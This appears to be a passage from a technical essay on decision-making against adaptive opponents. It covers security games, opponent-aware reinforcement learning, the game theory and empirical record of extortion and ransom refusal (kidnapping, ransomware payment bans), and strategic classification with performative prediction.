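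*Taking It for a Test Drive* (Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer trial that made that comparison. For five months, rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometres of the same protected area, including places where the model predicted high and low levels of snaring. They found more snares and snared animals where the model had predicted more snaring.

The trial supports the model's predictions of R(π), where π is roughly the existing patrol pattern. It doesn't show where poachers would go if the park moved its patrols to the predicted places, or whether total poaching in the park would fall.

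### Thinking one step ahead

Quantal response describes an opponent who chooses imprecisely. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's 1994 level-k model covers opponents who choose well but misjudge how much thought the agent has given to them. A level-0 player ignores the other side. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on.

In a variant of the earlier example with targets worth 6 and 3, the thief can't see the guard. A level-0 thief heads for the richer target, so a level-1 guard stands there. A level-2 thief expects this and takes the poorer target, so a level-3 guard waits at that one. Each guard catches the thief one level below. But a level-3 guard who meets a level-0 thief leaves the richer target unprotected and loses 6 a night, while a level-1 guard would lose nothing.

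### Threatened Markov decision processes

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, build such predictions into a learning algorithm. Their threatened Markov decision process adds two things to the ordinary kind: the opponent's actions b, and the agent's belief p(b|s) about how likely each one is in state s. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a, b) for every pair of actions. After receiving reward r and reaching state s', it makes the update

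Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a, b) + η[r + γ max_a' Σ_b' p(b'|s')Q(s', a', b')],

where η is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. To choose an action, the agent averages Q(s, a, b) over the opponent's possible actions, weighted by its belief, and usually takes the action with the highest average. An ordinary Q-learner stores a single value for each of its own actions, so it has to relearn that value when the opponent changes. Here the agent can keep its payoff estimates and revise only its forecast.

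A level-1 agent predicts the opponent's next action from how often the opponent has taken each action before. A level-2 agent models the opponent as a level-1 learner, trains that model on the interactions so far, and predicts that the opponent will take the action the model rates highest.

In one test, the agent opened one of two boxes, one holding a reward of 50 and the other a penalty of 50. The opponent tracked the agent's recent choices and put the reward in the box the agent seemed less likely to open. Over 5,000 rounds, an ordinary Q-learner averaged close to −20. A level-1 agent that gave more weight to recent moves averaged about 0, and a level-2 agent averaged about 40. The level-2 agent modelled the opponent as a learner, while the opponent actually followed a simpler rule, so a rough model was enough in this case.

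Gallego and colleagues then tried stronger opponents. When two level-2 players faced each other, they chose each box half the time and averaged zero reward, as in a Nash equilibrium. A level-3 agent beat a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it overestimated that opponent's foresight. The researchers then had the agent keep both models of the opponent and count how often each correctly predicted the opponent's move. The agent soon assigned most of its probability to the correct model, and its rewards recovered.

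A later version of the paper adds the game of Chicken, in which two players who both refuse to yield get −4 each. One opponent was LOQA, an algorithm designed to influence how the other player learns. A level-2 agent kept predicting that LOQA would yield, but LOQA never did, so both kept getting −4. An agent with several opponent models inferred that LOQA would never yield, so it yielded and got −2, the best result available. No single level was best against every opponent.

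In this approach, the agent treats its forecast p(b|s) as fixed while choosing its action. It therefore looks for a good reply to what the opponent is about to do, as in V(π', R(π)), and does not work out how the opponent would respond if the agent permanently changed its policy. Reasoning at a higher level improves the forecast but does not remove this limitation. Gallego and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge also requires the opponent's policy to stay the same.

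### Planning with a belief about the opponent

Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, use the same framework for planning. Their agent has, or estimates, the transition probabilities P(s'|s, a, b) and repeatedly applies

V(s, b) ← max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s, a, b)[r + γ Σ_b' p(b'|s')V(s', b')].

The agent estimates how likely the opponent is to take action b in state s from the actions it has seen the opponent take there. It adds one to the count for each action, then divides the result for b by the total for all actions.

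They tested it on a small grid where two players race for two coins. A player who collects both wins, and one coin each is a draw. A move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time. Ružejnikov and Guy ran each pairing 1,000 times for 40,000 episodes, and counted the planner's results in the last 100 episodes of each run:

| Planner | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
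| Knows the movement rules and the opponent's policy | Walks to the nearest coin | 18.5% | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| Knows the movement rules | Walks to the nearest coin | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Must learn the movement rules | Walks to the nearest coin | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |
| Must learn the movement rules | Ordinary Q-learner | 26.9% | 4.1% | 69.0% |
| Must learn the movement rules | Opponent-aware Q-learner | 38.2% | 1.7% | 60.2% |

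The first two rows show that the agent learned the opponent's policy well enough to do almost as well as if it had known that policy from the start. The third row shows how much the agent depended on knowing how the grid works. Without that knowledge, it lost more often than it won against an opponent following one simple rule, although that opponent had the advantage of knowing where the coins were.

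In the last two rows, Gallego and colleagues' opponent-aware learner did worse against the planner than an ordinary Q-learner did. Ružejnikov and Guy attribute this to the learner's table, which has an entry for every pair of actions and so, in this case, four times as many entries to learn. Modelling an opponent can therefore slow an agent's learning enough to outweigh the benefit of predicting what the opponent will do.

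The planner also assumes that the opponent's policy eventually settles. It never discards old observations, so each new one changes its belief less, and it would be slow to detect a late change in the opponent's tactics. Both versions of the framework require that, after each round, the agent can see what the opponent did, which a company with an undetected intruder can't do.

### Environments that react only so far

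Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, describe a whole range of opponents with one number. The environment has a default behaviour Q(z), which it would follow if it knew nothing about the agent. Once it has some information about the agent's policy, it shifts to

P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(βU(z)),

where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment does z. A positive β describes a friendly environment and a negative β a hostile one. The size of β limits how far the environment can move from its default, and Ortega and Legg interpret this as a limit on how much information it can use. The formula resembles quantal response, except that the environment reacts to the agent's payoff instead of its own.

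In their simplest example, the environment hides a reward of 1 behind one of two arms of a slot machine, and by default it favours the second arm by 60% to 40%. Applying the formula to an agent that always pulls the second arm gives these average rewards:

| β | Environment | Always pull arm 2 | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Indifferent | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| −1 | Hostile | 0.36 | 0.50 |
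| −2 | Very hostile | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The agent should be predictable if the environment is friendly and should randomise if it is hostile. As β tends to negative infinity, the environment does the agent as much harm as it can, and the agent should plan for the worst case. Finite negative values of β represent milder hostility, which a worst-case planner would ignore.

It also suggests a way to detect a reactive environment. The agent can pull each arm equally often under two policies, once by tossing coins and once in a fixed order. If the environment responds only to the pulls, the average reward from each arm should be about the same both times. A clear difference means that the environment is also responding to the policy.

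The model covers a single interaction, so an agent can learn β from experience only with further assumptions, such as that β stays constant. The model also describes every environment by whether it helps or harms the agent, so a model based on the opponent's own payoffs, such as quantal response, suits the impatient driver better.

### Opponents who know the model

A behavioural model fitted to past attackers may fail against an opponent who has worked out what it predicts. For example, suppose a guard always stands at the richer of the two targets because past thieves chose at random. Once a thief works this out, the guard loses 3 a night, compared with 2 under the maximin strategy. In the pirate game, a student who guessed that the pirates would wait behind the tempting doors could have robbed another door. Opponents may also attack in unusual ways to deceive the defender by distorting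 the data.

Pita, John and colleagues reply with a method called MATCH, which limits the damage from wrong predictions. MATCH plans for an attacker who best-responds, but requires that if he does anything else, the defender loses at most β times what he gives up. (This β is unrelated to Ortega and Legg's.) The effect is easy to work out for the game with three targets. Under the policy that covers them with 34%, 34% and 32%, an attacker who switches from the third target to the first gives up 0.02 and costs the defender 0.62, which is 31 times as much. With β = 1, MATCH changes the coverage as follows:

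| Policy | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Reward if he attacks 3 | If he attacks 2 | If he attacks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Stackelberg | 34%, 34%, 32% | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Maximin | 55%, 27%, 18% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

MATCH gives up some of the defender's reward against a perfectly rational attacker in return for more protection against any other attacker. Setting β = 0 gives the maximin strategy, and a very large β gives the Stackelberg strategy. MATCH also makes the prediction less fragile. The attacker would prefer the first target to the third only if he valued the first 43% more than the defender thinks, instead of about 3% more. The cap still relies on the defender's estimate of what the attacker gives up, so it weakens if that estimate is badly wrong.

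Pita, John and colleagues tested MATCH and other defences on 253 people who played 5,956 games online. MATCH outperformed the leading quantal-response defence, and this result seemed to favour capping losses over modelling people. Thanh Nguyen and colleagues reversed the result in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), with 547 people and 11,102 games. They changed the quantal-response model so that attackers weigh the chance of capture, the reward and the penalty separately, instead of calculating an expected payoff. The defence built on this model significantly outperformed MATCH.

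Nguyen and colleagues also recruited security intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than the online workers. The fitted model still outperformed MATCH against them, but by a smaller margin. A defender with plenty of data on ordinary offenders can therefore rely on a fitted model, while one that expects professionals has more reason to give up some expected payoff to limit its losses.

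## Opponents who attack only if the agent gives in

Unlike a thief who takes unguarded silver, an extortionist gets nothing unless his victim hands it over, so whether he makes a threat depends on how he expects the victim to respond. The agent's defence in this case is its disposition to pay or refuse, and R(π) is the opponent's decision whether to threaten.

Suppose an extortionist demands 100 and threatens to do 300 worth of damage if the agent refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost him 25. An agent that believes the threat expects to lose 100 by paying and 300 by refusing, so paying looks better by 200. But this comparison takes the threat as given, as V(π', R(π)) does.

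The extortionist decides earlier whether to make a threat. If he expects the agent to pay with probability p, a threat earns him 100p − 25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 1/5. He therefore gains nothing on average by threatening an agent known to pay at most one time in five.

| Agent pays | Extortionist expects | Threat? | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −25 | No | 0 |
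| 20% of the time | 0 | No | 0 |
| 30% of the time | 12.5 | Yes | 240 |
| 50% of the time | 37.5 | Yes | 200 |
| Always | 100 | Yes | 100 |

Refusing most threats but not all of them is the worst policy in the table. An agent that pays 30% of the time attracts threats and then usually suffers the damage, so it would do better to pay every time.

For a demand D and a cost C of carrying out the threat, the threshold is C/(C + D), which does not depend on the threatened harm. A larger harm makes paying more tempting, but it makes the threat more profitable only if the agent gives in.

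### How refusal can fail

For a policy of never paying to deter an extortionist, he has to know which agent he is threatening. If he can't tell one victim from another and 30% of them pay, he expects 12.5 from threatening anybody, including an agent that never pays. That agent loses 300 each time. Its refusals lower the average payment rate, but most of the benefit goes to other victims.

The opponent must also believe the refusal. If an agent announces that it will never pay, but the opponent thinks there is an even chance that it will change its mind, he expects a payoff of 37.5 and makes the threat. The agent must then either pay or suffer the damage.

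Some opponents attack even if the agent refuses to pay, because they want to do damage or haven't thought about the payoffs. Suppose ten extortionists would threaten an agent that pays, and paying them all costs 1,000. If each attack on an agent that refuses costs it 300, refusing is the better policy only if at most three of the ten would still attack.

Finally, the extortionist may commit first. If he has visibly committed to threatening everyone and punishing every refusal, the agent's policy no longer affects whether he makes the threat, and paying is the agent's best response. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the extortionist's second.

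| | He threatens only those who would pay | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent refuses** | 0, 0 | −300, −25 |
| **Agent pays if threatened** | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are both Nash equilibria, and whoever commits first can pick between them. If both sides commit without seeing the other's choice, they end up in the top-right cell, which is the worst for both. An agent could resolve to refuse even extortionists who committed first, but that helps only against those who foresee the refusal before they commit.

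### Schelling and the credibility of threats

The extortionist also has a credibility problem, because once the agent has refused, carrying out the threat costs him 25 and earns him nothing. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because people wouldn't expect a calmer man to go through with it.

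Schelling argued more broadly that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. A Stackelberg leader gains from commitment in the same way, and here both sides can commit. An agent that can't reach its money can't give in, so an extortionist who knows this has no reason to threaten it. An extortionist can commit by letting someone who enjoys carrying out threats decide whether to carry out this one.

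### The chain-store paradox

An agent without such a device might hope to deter extortionists by refusing the first few. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this hope conflicts with standard game theory. In his example, a chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both. Fighting early rivals to deter later ones seems sensible.

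In an extortion version of this, twenty extortionists arrive one after another. When the twentieth makes his threat, the agent has nobody left to deter, so it pays. The twentieth therefore makes his threat whatever happened before. This means that refusing the nineteenth can't deter anybody, so the agent pays him too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier extortionist. The agent pays all twenty and loses 2,000. Selten found the logic valid but thought that deterrence would work in practice, and he called the conflict a paradox.

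In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the chain-store paradox by adding a little doubt about the agent's type. Suppose extortionists think there is a 1% chance the agent is a stubborn type that never pays, and each of them sees how the agent answered earlier threats. An ordinary agent then has a reason to imitate the stubborn type. Extortionists foresee this and mostly stay away until few rounds remain.

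Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1989 argument limits how much the imitation can cost. An extortionist makes a threat only if he thinks the probability of refusal is below 80%. The stubborn type always refuses, so by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies the probability that the agent is that type by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. After twenty refusals that probability has risen from 1% to at least 87%, so nobody threatens the agent again. An agent that always refuses therefore faces at most twenty threats and loses at most 6,000. Paying costs 100 each time, so refusing is certain to be better if more than sixty extortionists would come to an agent that pays.

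A reputation of this kind builds slowly, but the stubborn type never pays, so after a single known payment opponents assign zero probability to the agent being that type. The argument is also of little help to an agent that expects only a few threats, or whose refusals nobody hears about.

### XOR blackmail

Suppose the agent has no reputation to protect and has made no binding commitment, but the extortionist predicted its answer before deciding whether to threaten it. Decision theories differ on whether the agent should pay if threatened. Causal decision theory recommends paying, because refusing now can't undo the threat. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence of, also recommends paying, because the agent already knows about the threat. Functional decision theory evaluates each answer as the output of the agent's decision procedure, which determines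 both what the agent does and what others predict it will do. It recommends refusing, because a procedure that refuses would probably not have drawn the threat.

A stranger case separates causal from evidential decision theory. In XOR blackmail, which Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discuss in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict the owner perfectly. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 only when exactly one of these statements is true:

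- there are no termites, and the owner will pay;
- there are termites, and the owner will not pay.

An owner who has received the letter can reason that she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying the $1,000, because by refusing she would learn that she has lost $1,000,000. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

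| Policy | How often the letter comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $10,000 |

Owners who pay and owners who refuse have termites equally often. Those who pay receive more letters, and their extra $990 buys only evidence that they have no termites. An agent using causal decision theory pays the extortionist but not the letter-writer, one using evidential decision theory pays both, and one using functional decision theory pays neither. An evidential agent that settled on a policy before any letter came would also refuse, because at that point neither policy is evidence about termites.

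The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to functional decision theory in 2018 with a case of ordinary blackmail. Someone who already faces the threat can still avoid ruin by paying, and it doesn't help him that people like him are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz added that a vengeful causal reasoner would also be a poor target. The dispute is over whether to judge the act in the situation the agent has reached or the policy across all the situations it might have reached. A designer who chooses a policy before any threats arrive doesn't need to settle this, since all three theories then favour a disposition to refuse, provided that opponents respond to it.

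### Do refusals deter kidnappers?

Since 1973, the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers. In a RAND Corporation study, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) finds little historical evidence that the policy has reduced kidnappings. He suggests that kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care.

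A database of terrorist kidnappings from 1970 to 2016 includes 356 Americans. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals took 18 of them, and these kidnappers probably knew nothing of American policy. Kidnappers who did know the policy had reason to doubt it, because in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. The kidnappers took more people while the deliveries were going on. The perpetrators in another 118 cases are unknown, but most seem to have been criminals who wanted cash. They could still hope for money from a family or an employer, because the policy binds only the government. Groups that want publicity also get it whether or not anyone pays.

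Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reach a conclusion more favourable to the policy of refusing concessions. They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model to identify when the rate of kidnapping shifted. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978. On this view, Americans remained frequent targets, but kidnappers would have taken even more of them without the policy.

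Raw counts of hostages can't show whether refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States, which refuses concessions, had the most, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain, which also refuses them, with 137. But these figures don't adjust for how many citizens of each country were living or travelling where kidnappers operate, and they can't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if the United States had paid.

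Brandt and colleagues try to estimate that missing number, which makes their study more relevant to the question, but their estimate depends on separating the effect of concessions from everything else that changed. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda groups carried out some of the kidnappings after 2001 in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. He also doubts that kidnappers usually know a victim's nationality beforehand. The groups of countries also differed less than their public positions suggest. In 2001–2013, captors obtained concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the countries with a reputation for paying.

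Refusal also affects the people already captured. New America found that 43% of American hostages had died, remained captive or were unaccounted for, against an average of 19% for all Westerners. For a rough comparison, suppose that refusing leads to 100 kidnappings and conceding to 187, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. At New America's rates, 43 hostages would not return under refusal and about 36 under concessions. This comparison is biased against refusal, because part of the difference in survival probably reflects hostility to the United States rather than its ransom policy, and because it leaves out the other attacks that ransoms pay for. Still, a policy that deters many kidnappings can also lead to hostages' deaths.

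### Making payment impossible

When a government refuses kidnappers' demands but private parties meet them, kidnappers can target the private parties instead. Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives, and Jenkins reports that their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in $1 million, a sum that took Uruguay's guerrillas about thirty bank robberies.

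Italy tried to close this gap with a law of March 1991 that allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim and the victim's close family. The law imposed Schelling's device on people who would otherwise pay. Ransom kidnapping largely disappeared, but *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) shows that the decline began well before the law. Italy averaged 46 kidnappings a year in 1974–84 and ten a year in 1985–94. Barbieri and Mete treat the law and the growing appeal of the drugs trade as only part of the explanation, along with party politics and the conduct of the police.

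The economic model in Vannini, Detotto and McCannon's *Ransom Kidnapping* supports the idea that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent. It also allows for side effects on how long captivity lasts and how many hostages die.

Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on payment. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic cases, yet such kidnappings are rare because the police usually catch the culprits. We can add this to the ransom example by giving the extortionist an expected punishment equivalent to losing more than 100. The threat then isn't worth making, even to an agent that always pays.

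### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that a gang can demand payment. Leaving files locked costs the gang almost nothing, so C is close to zero and the main cost is k, the cost of mounting the attack. The attack is profitable if p is above k/D. A gang that spends $10,000 on each attack and demands $1,000,000 makes a profit if more than one victim in a hundred pays.

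Actual payment rates are far above that. According to figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, fewer than 30% of victims paid in 2025, but their payments totalled about $820 million (Zorz 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*). A gang that can't tell in advance which victims will pay still has reason to attack them all.

Britain plans to require a group of victims that ransomware gangs can recognise to refuse ransom demands. The government consulted on this in January 2025 and confirmed the plan in July. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) that the National Security Bill would ban payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. According to CircleID's *UK Proposes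 Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*, medium and large organisations would have to report attacks within 72 hours, and those outside the ban would have to tell the government within 24 hours of paying a ransom. None of this was in force in early December 2026.

A legal ban is more believable than a hospital's own promise not to pay, because a manager can't easily reverse a ban during a crisis. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government had not explained how it would enforce the ban. It quotes James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT as saying that many public bodies already had policies against paying and that he expects gangs to turn to organisations outside the ban. If he is right about existing policies, the ban will lower p by less than it seems to. Zorz reports that participants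 in a workshop at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, also doubted that the ban would deter attackers.

The reporting rules should eventually provide better data, but they will make comparisons with earlier years harder. The government believes that many attacks go unreported, so the recorded number could rise after the rules take effect even if gangs attack less often.

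## Filters and classifiers whose subjects adapt

A spam filter, credit score or entrance test applies to thousands of people, whereas an extortionist deals with one victim at a time. Each person can decide how much to change in order to pass. These filters, scores and tests are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "admit" and "reject" by their measured features. In strategic classification, a designer publishes a classifier, people can spend money or effort to change their features, and the designer judges the classifier by how well it sorts people after they have changed.

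*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books at home should help to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the number affects admission can buy many that nobody reads.

### From spam filters to admissions

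In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes the game in three steps. The designer first trains a filter as if nobody had tampered with the messages. The spammer, who incurs a penalty for each change to a message, then finds the changes that get it past the filter with the smallest total penalty. (People who attack the filters on language models run a similar search.) Finally, the designer works out how the spammer would disguise each possible message and adjusts the filter accordingly. This requires the designer to know the spammer's penalties and aims, which the 2021 work calls unrealistic in security.

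In 2011, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer recast the problem as a Stackelberg game with the designer as leader. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) counts their model among the first of this kind.

Hardt and colleagues kept the Stackelberg structure but changed the follower's aims. Early work on spam often used zero-sum games, and these fit admissions badly, because a college and a good student both gain when the student gets in. In their model, a person with features x moves to the features x' that maximise

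f(x') − c(x, x'),

where f(x') is the value of the classifier's decision and c(x, x') is the cost of the change. People who already pass therefore change nothing. Those who fail change just enough to pass, if that costs less than passing is worth. The designer wants the decision on the changed features to match the person's true class. The model assumes that people know the rule exactly, whereas in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) they have to estimate it from examples.

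### An entrance test with a cutoff

Suppose a college admits applicants by a test score. Their true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with a true score of at least 0.6 are qualified. Admission is worth 1 to every applicant. Coaching in exam tricks raises a score without making anyone better qualified, and it costs 0.5 for each 0.1 added to the score. Applicants will therefore pay to raise their scores by at most 0.2.

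With a cutoff of 0.6, an applicant whose true score is 0.45 pays 0.75 for coaching and gets in. Everyone else with a true score of at least 0.4 also gets in. The table gives shares of all applicants.

| Cutoff | Lowest true score admitted | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly rejected | Qualified but must pay to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
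| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The most accurate cutoff is 0.8, which is the qualifying score plus the rise that applicants are willing to buy. The college has to know the size of that rise to choose this cutoff in advance. If it guessed 0.1, it would set the cutoff at 0.7 and wrongly admit a tenth of the applicants. If it guessed 0.3, it would set the cutoff at 0.9 and wrongly reject a tenth.

Real classifiers use many features, but Hardt and colleagues show that the designer can still reduce the problem to choosing a single number if the cost of changing features is separable. A separable cost has the form c₂(x') − c₁(x), or zero where that is negative. The cost of coaching is separable, since it is 5x' − 5x. With a separable cost, a person passes if c₁(x) is high enough that getting the lowest-cost passing features costs no more than passing is worth. Any published rule therefore admits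 everyone above some level of c₁(x), however complicated the rule is, and the designer only has to find the best level. Hardt and colleagues give a fast algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard.

They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were substantially wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' changes with a cost function of their own, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

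### Retraining on altered scores

Many designers do not model the response at all. They wait for new data and refit the classifier. Suppose that the college starts with a cutoff of 0.60, works to two decimal places, and eventually learns who was qualified, even among those it rejected. (This is generous, since a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.)

In the first year, a fifth of the applicants score exactly 0.60. These are the applicants who paid for coaching, and none of them is qualified. On these data, a cutoff of 0.61 would have rejected them all, along with the 1% of applicants who honestly scored between 0.60 and 0.61. The college therefore raises the cutoff to 0.61 and expects 1% errors. But the next applicants pay for coaching up to 0.61, and the college wrongly admits 19% of them. The college estimated V(π', R(π)) but received V(π', R(π')).

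As the cutoff rises, the cluster of altered scores moves up with it and includes more qualified people.

| Current cutoff | Errors now | Errors predicted for a cutoff 0.01 higher | Errors after applicants respond to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 15% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.69 | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 11% | 9% |

After ten rounds the cutoff is 0.70, and half of the cluster is qualified. The college now predicts from the data that a higher cutoff would increase errors, so it stops there, although it still wrongly admits a tenth of all applicants. In fact, a higher cutoff would have reduced errors again.

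Perdomo and colleagues have names for the two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself, so retraining gives no reason to change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better after people had responded to that other model. With D(θ) again for the data that model θ produces, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z, the two definitions are:

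- stable: θ_PS minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_PS);
- optimal: θ_PO minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ).

A stable model is the counterpart of a strongly ratifiable policy, and Perdomo and colleagues show that the optimal model is the designer's Stackelberg commitment. In the example, the optimal cutoff is 0.80, but every cutoff from 0.70 to 0.80 is stable if the college keeps its current cutoff when another would do equally well. Retraining from 0.60 stops at 0.70, the worst of the stable cutoffs, because it reaches that one first.

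*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why an optimal model is usually harder to find than a stable one. A designer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, the designer must know how all other models would perform, each on the data it would produce.

A model of how applicants respond can supply that knowledge. After the first year, the college would see no applicants with scores between 0.40 and 0.60 and many at exactly 0.60. It could infer that applicants can raise their scores by 0.2, and move its cutoff straight to 0.80. Real applicants face different costs, so the gap would be less clear, but the altered data would still contain some evidence of how they respond.

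### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far their distribution can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The shift is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the least average distance the data points must move to turn one into the other. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes.

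The condition comes from comparing two models whose parameters differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature γ, the best parameters for the two sets of data then differ by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance from a stable model by a factor of about a thousand.

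Retraining can fail if any of these assumptions doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues give a case with a linear loss in which the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the response. The theorem also doesn't cover the entrance test, because the number of errors changes in jumps rather than smoothly.

Under similar assumptions, they also limit the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

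‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. Halving the sensitivity halves this limit. A designer whose subjects respond only weakly can therefore retrain and end up near the optimum.

One of their examples shows that the optimum can have its own drawbacks. The example uses a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, but we can restate it in terms of loans. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers would normally repay 70% of the time and the other half 30%. The lender offers better terms to borrowers it expects to repay, so each point that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the repayment rate 0.2 points in the same direction. Retraining raises the forecast for the better group from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%. The forecast for the other group settles at 25%, and both forecasts are accurate.

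The forecasts with the lowest squared error once borrowers respond are about 83% and 17%, although actual repayment is then about 77% and 23%. Exaggerating lowers the lender's average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 because more extreme repayment rates are easier to predict, but the weaker group defaults more often. These forecasts are optimal only for the loss the designer chose to measure, which gives no weight to the borrowers' welfare.

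### Stability without restricting the response

The assumption that a small change in the model has only a small effect often fails. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction can move a pupil across the cutoff and greatly change the outcome.

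A stable model may not exist in such cases. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance of a jam on a certain road. If the forecast is above one half, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they take it and it jams. No forecast is stable, and an app that refits to the previous day alone swings between 0 and 1. Even when a stable model exists, it can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), by Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues, shows that finding one can be PPAD-hard when subjects respond strongly to the model. This makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast method.

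Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the designer choose at random among several models. They start from any no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the same data. This guarantee holds even if an adversary picks each round's loss after seeing the model, so it also holds when the loss comes from people responding to the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that, however people respond, an even mixture of all the models deployed over T rounds is stable, up to an error equal to the regret divided by T.

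In the traffic example, the app could forecast the average of all past outcomes. If its first forecast were 0, the next ones would be 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The road would jam every other day, and in the long run no fixed forecast would have predicted those outcomes noticeably better.

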